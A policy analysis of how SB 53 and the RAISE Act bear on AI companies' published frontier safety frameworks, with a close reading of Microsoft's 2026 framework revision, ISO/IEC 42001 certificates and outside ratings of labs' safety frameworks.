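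A company could therefore argue that its promises about manipulation aren't legally part of its framework. The attorney general could reply that the company published one document, called it a frontier framework, and must comply with all of it. The attorney general's reading fits the law's aim of making published promises reliable, but the definition gives the company a serious argument.

Both laws exclude risks from lawful activity by the federal government. They would therefore do little about Google's agreement with the Pentagon, even if Google's frontier framework covered military customers.

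### Why the company-wide rules are harder to enforce

If Google failed to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, as its frontier framework requires, California's attorney general could seek a penalty without identifying anyone who was harmed. But neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone the power to enforce an internal Google policy that requires testing whether a hiring tool treats women fairly.

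Other laws still apply to the hiring tool. If it discriminates, the employer and perhaps Google could be liable under discrimination law. If Google told customers that it had run the test, consumer protection law might apply. The EU has separate rules for AI in areas such as employment, and privacy law limits how any of these products can use personal data. Many of the harms that the voluntary company-wide rules address are therefore illegal.

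A regulator can act on a missed test for weapons risks before a disaster, while enforcement over an unfair or addictive product often begins after people have complained. A good first step would be to require large companies to publish their main company-wide rules and explain material changes, as they already must for frontier frameworks. This would be better than attaching a fine to every internal fairness test, because companies would respond to fines by writing fewer tests.

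### Microsoft's change log

Microsoft's February 2026 revision shows how a new law can alter a framework. The change log lists five changes, plus "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency". It records adjustments to how often Microsoft updates the framework and to its repeat assessments, but not the direction of those adjustments. Comparing the two editions gives a fuller account.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect on the written promise |
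|---|---|---|---|
| Models to screen | Those expected to have frontier capabilities, or above 10^26 operations | Those covered by frontier AI laws, plus heavy fine-tunes | Broader for some models, narrower for others |
| Dangerous abilities | Three | Five | Broader, though the new two have no levels yet |
| Screening before release | Three stages | Four, with one after post-training | Stronger |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in risk | Weaker |
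| Discussion of the framework | Every six months | At least every 12 months | Weaker |
| Publication of changes | Where appropriate | Within 30 days, if material | Stronger |
| Outside evaluators | Used as appropriate | Independent internal experts decide, and Microsoft discloses their role where applicable | Stronger |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Named as one possible method | Not mentioned | Weaker |

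The revision therefore tightens some rules and loosens others. The most important change is that it removes the six-month deadline for deeper assessments, because attackers learn to get more out of a model even when the model itself hasn't changed. Under the 2025 wording, a model released in January would have had another deeper assessment by July. Now Microsoft has to decide that the risk has changed before another one is required.

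Microsoft kept the simpler screening every six months, and any model that shows frontier capabilities in it gets a deeper assessment. If that rule applies at every screening, Microsoft's most capable models could still get a deeper assessment twice a year. But the new edition can also be read as automatically requiring only the first deeper assessment, and Microsoft should clarify which reading it intends.

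It described the new scope as "aligning the scope [of] our framework to that of regulations", which means legislators determine which models the framework covers. The wording refers to "applicable laws, such as" those of the EU, California and New York, so a new law in another country could bring in more models without an amendment to the framework. California's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether the state should update its definition of a frontier model.

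A change in the law could also remove models from screening. If a court struck down both state laws and Microsoft trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for American customers only, the 2026 edition might not require Microsoft to screen it. The EU's rules wouldn't apply to a model that Microsoft didn't offer there. The 2025 edition would have required screening because of the model's size. Microsoft could restore that protection by keeping its own compute figure alongside the legal ones.

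### What "no shift in operational policy" could mean

In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft said that the changes to its framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If Microsoft means that nothing changed, this statement is hard to reconcile with the table. In the same report, Microsoft says that it updated its approach to frontier risks over the past year and revised the framework to address loss of control.

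Several explanations could reconcile these statements. Microsoft may already have been doing some of the things it added, such as letting independent experts choose outside evaluators. It may never have had a model that needed a second deeper assessment, in which case dropping the deadline changed nobody's work. Or its teams may still repeat the assessment every six months because an internal rule requires it.

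The last possibility deserves attention because it would let a promise lose its legal force while the work stayed the same. It could happen like this:

1. A company promises in its published framework to repeat a test every six months. If a law such as SB 53 covers the company, missing a test can lead to a penalty.
2. The company moves the deadline to its internal standard. The framework now requires a new test only when the risk changes.
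3. Engineers carry on testing every six months, so the company can truthfully say that its practice hasn't changed.
4. A year later, during a rush to release a model, the company changes the internal deadline to 12 months. It has no duty to publish this or give a reason, and nobody can penalise it for missing the old date.

The law gives companies a motive to avoid specific commitments, because it punishes them for breaking a specific promise but not for making a vague one. A cautious lawyer might advise removing every deadline that the law doesn't require, even those the company intends to meet.

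Microsoft removed the six-month deadline from its published framework, but there is no public evidence that it moved the deadline into the Standard or later relaxed it there. In its full transparency report, Microsoft describes the framework as a policy "maintained distinctly", with matching requirements in the Standard. However, it says on its web page about the report that the rebuilt Standard "integrates previously standalone policies", which might suggest that the framework is being absorbed. The 2026 text of the Standard and the dates of Microsoft's assessments would settle the question.

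Some legal protections would remain after such a move. SB 53 bans a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that moved a weapons test to an internal document and then stopped doing it could stay silent about the change, but it couldn't keep telling customers that the test happened.

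A better change log would make removed commitments much easier to detect. When a company removes a commitment from its framework, it should quote the old sentence, say whether the duty continues elsewhere, and give the reason. Microsoft could do this for the six-month assessment in about three lines.

### What ISO certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company chooses which products or services to include, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and writes procedures. An outside auditor reads the documents, interviews staff and checks a sample of records to see whether people follow those procedures. The auditor normally returns every year and repeats the full audit every three years.

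Microsoft says its certification covers a range of products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Because these are products and platforms, the certificates mainly cover the company-wide part of each company's governance, and only for the services listed.

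Certification is the closest thing to independent enforcement that the company-wide rules have. If an auditor found that Foundry's teams regularly skipped their own risk assessments, Microsoft would have to correct the problem or risk losing a certificate that business customers value. But the auditor checks how a company manages risk, not whether a particular model can help make a nerve agent, so a certificate for Foundry doesn't show that every model sold there is safe.

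### Scores for labs and frameworks

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, assesses companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the Winter 2025 edition, which preceded the current Summer 2026 one, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks, and governance. A panel of independent experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+, while Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D. The panel gave no company more than a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people.

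The index didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon in that edition. It graded Google's AI lab, but some of the evidence, such as whistleblowing policy, concerned the wider company. Because the C covers both, it can't be used to compare Google's frontier framework with its AI Principles. The grades also depend partly on experts' judgment about how much each area should count.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) covered only frontier frameworks. It scored twelve published ones, including those of all three companies, against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent.

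Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. Some of the low scores reflect a demanding comparison, since AI developers lack the decades of accident data that aircraft makers have. The paper predates the 2026 editions of Microsoft's and Google's frameworks, so some of its criticisms may no longer apply.

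Scoring a document can't show whether a company follows it. A company could gain points for promising monthly tests it never runs, while a more careful rival loses points for vague wording. An outside auditor could catch this by checking a random sample of releases against both sets of rules. For Microsoft, the auditor would also need the 2026 Standard.
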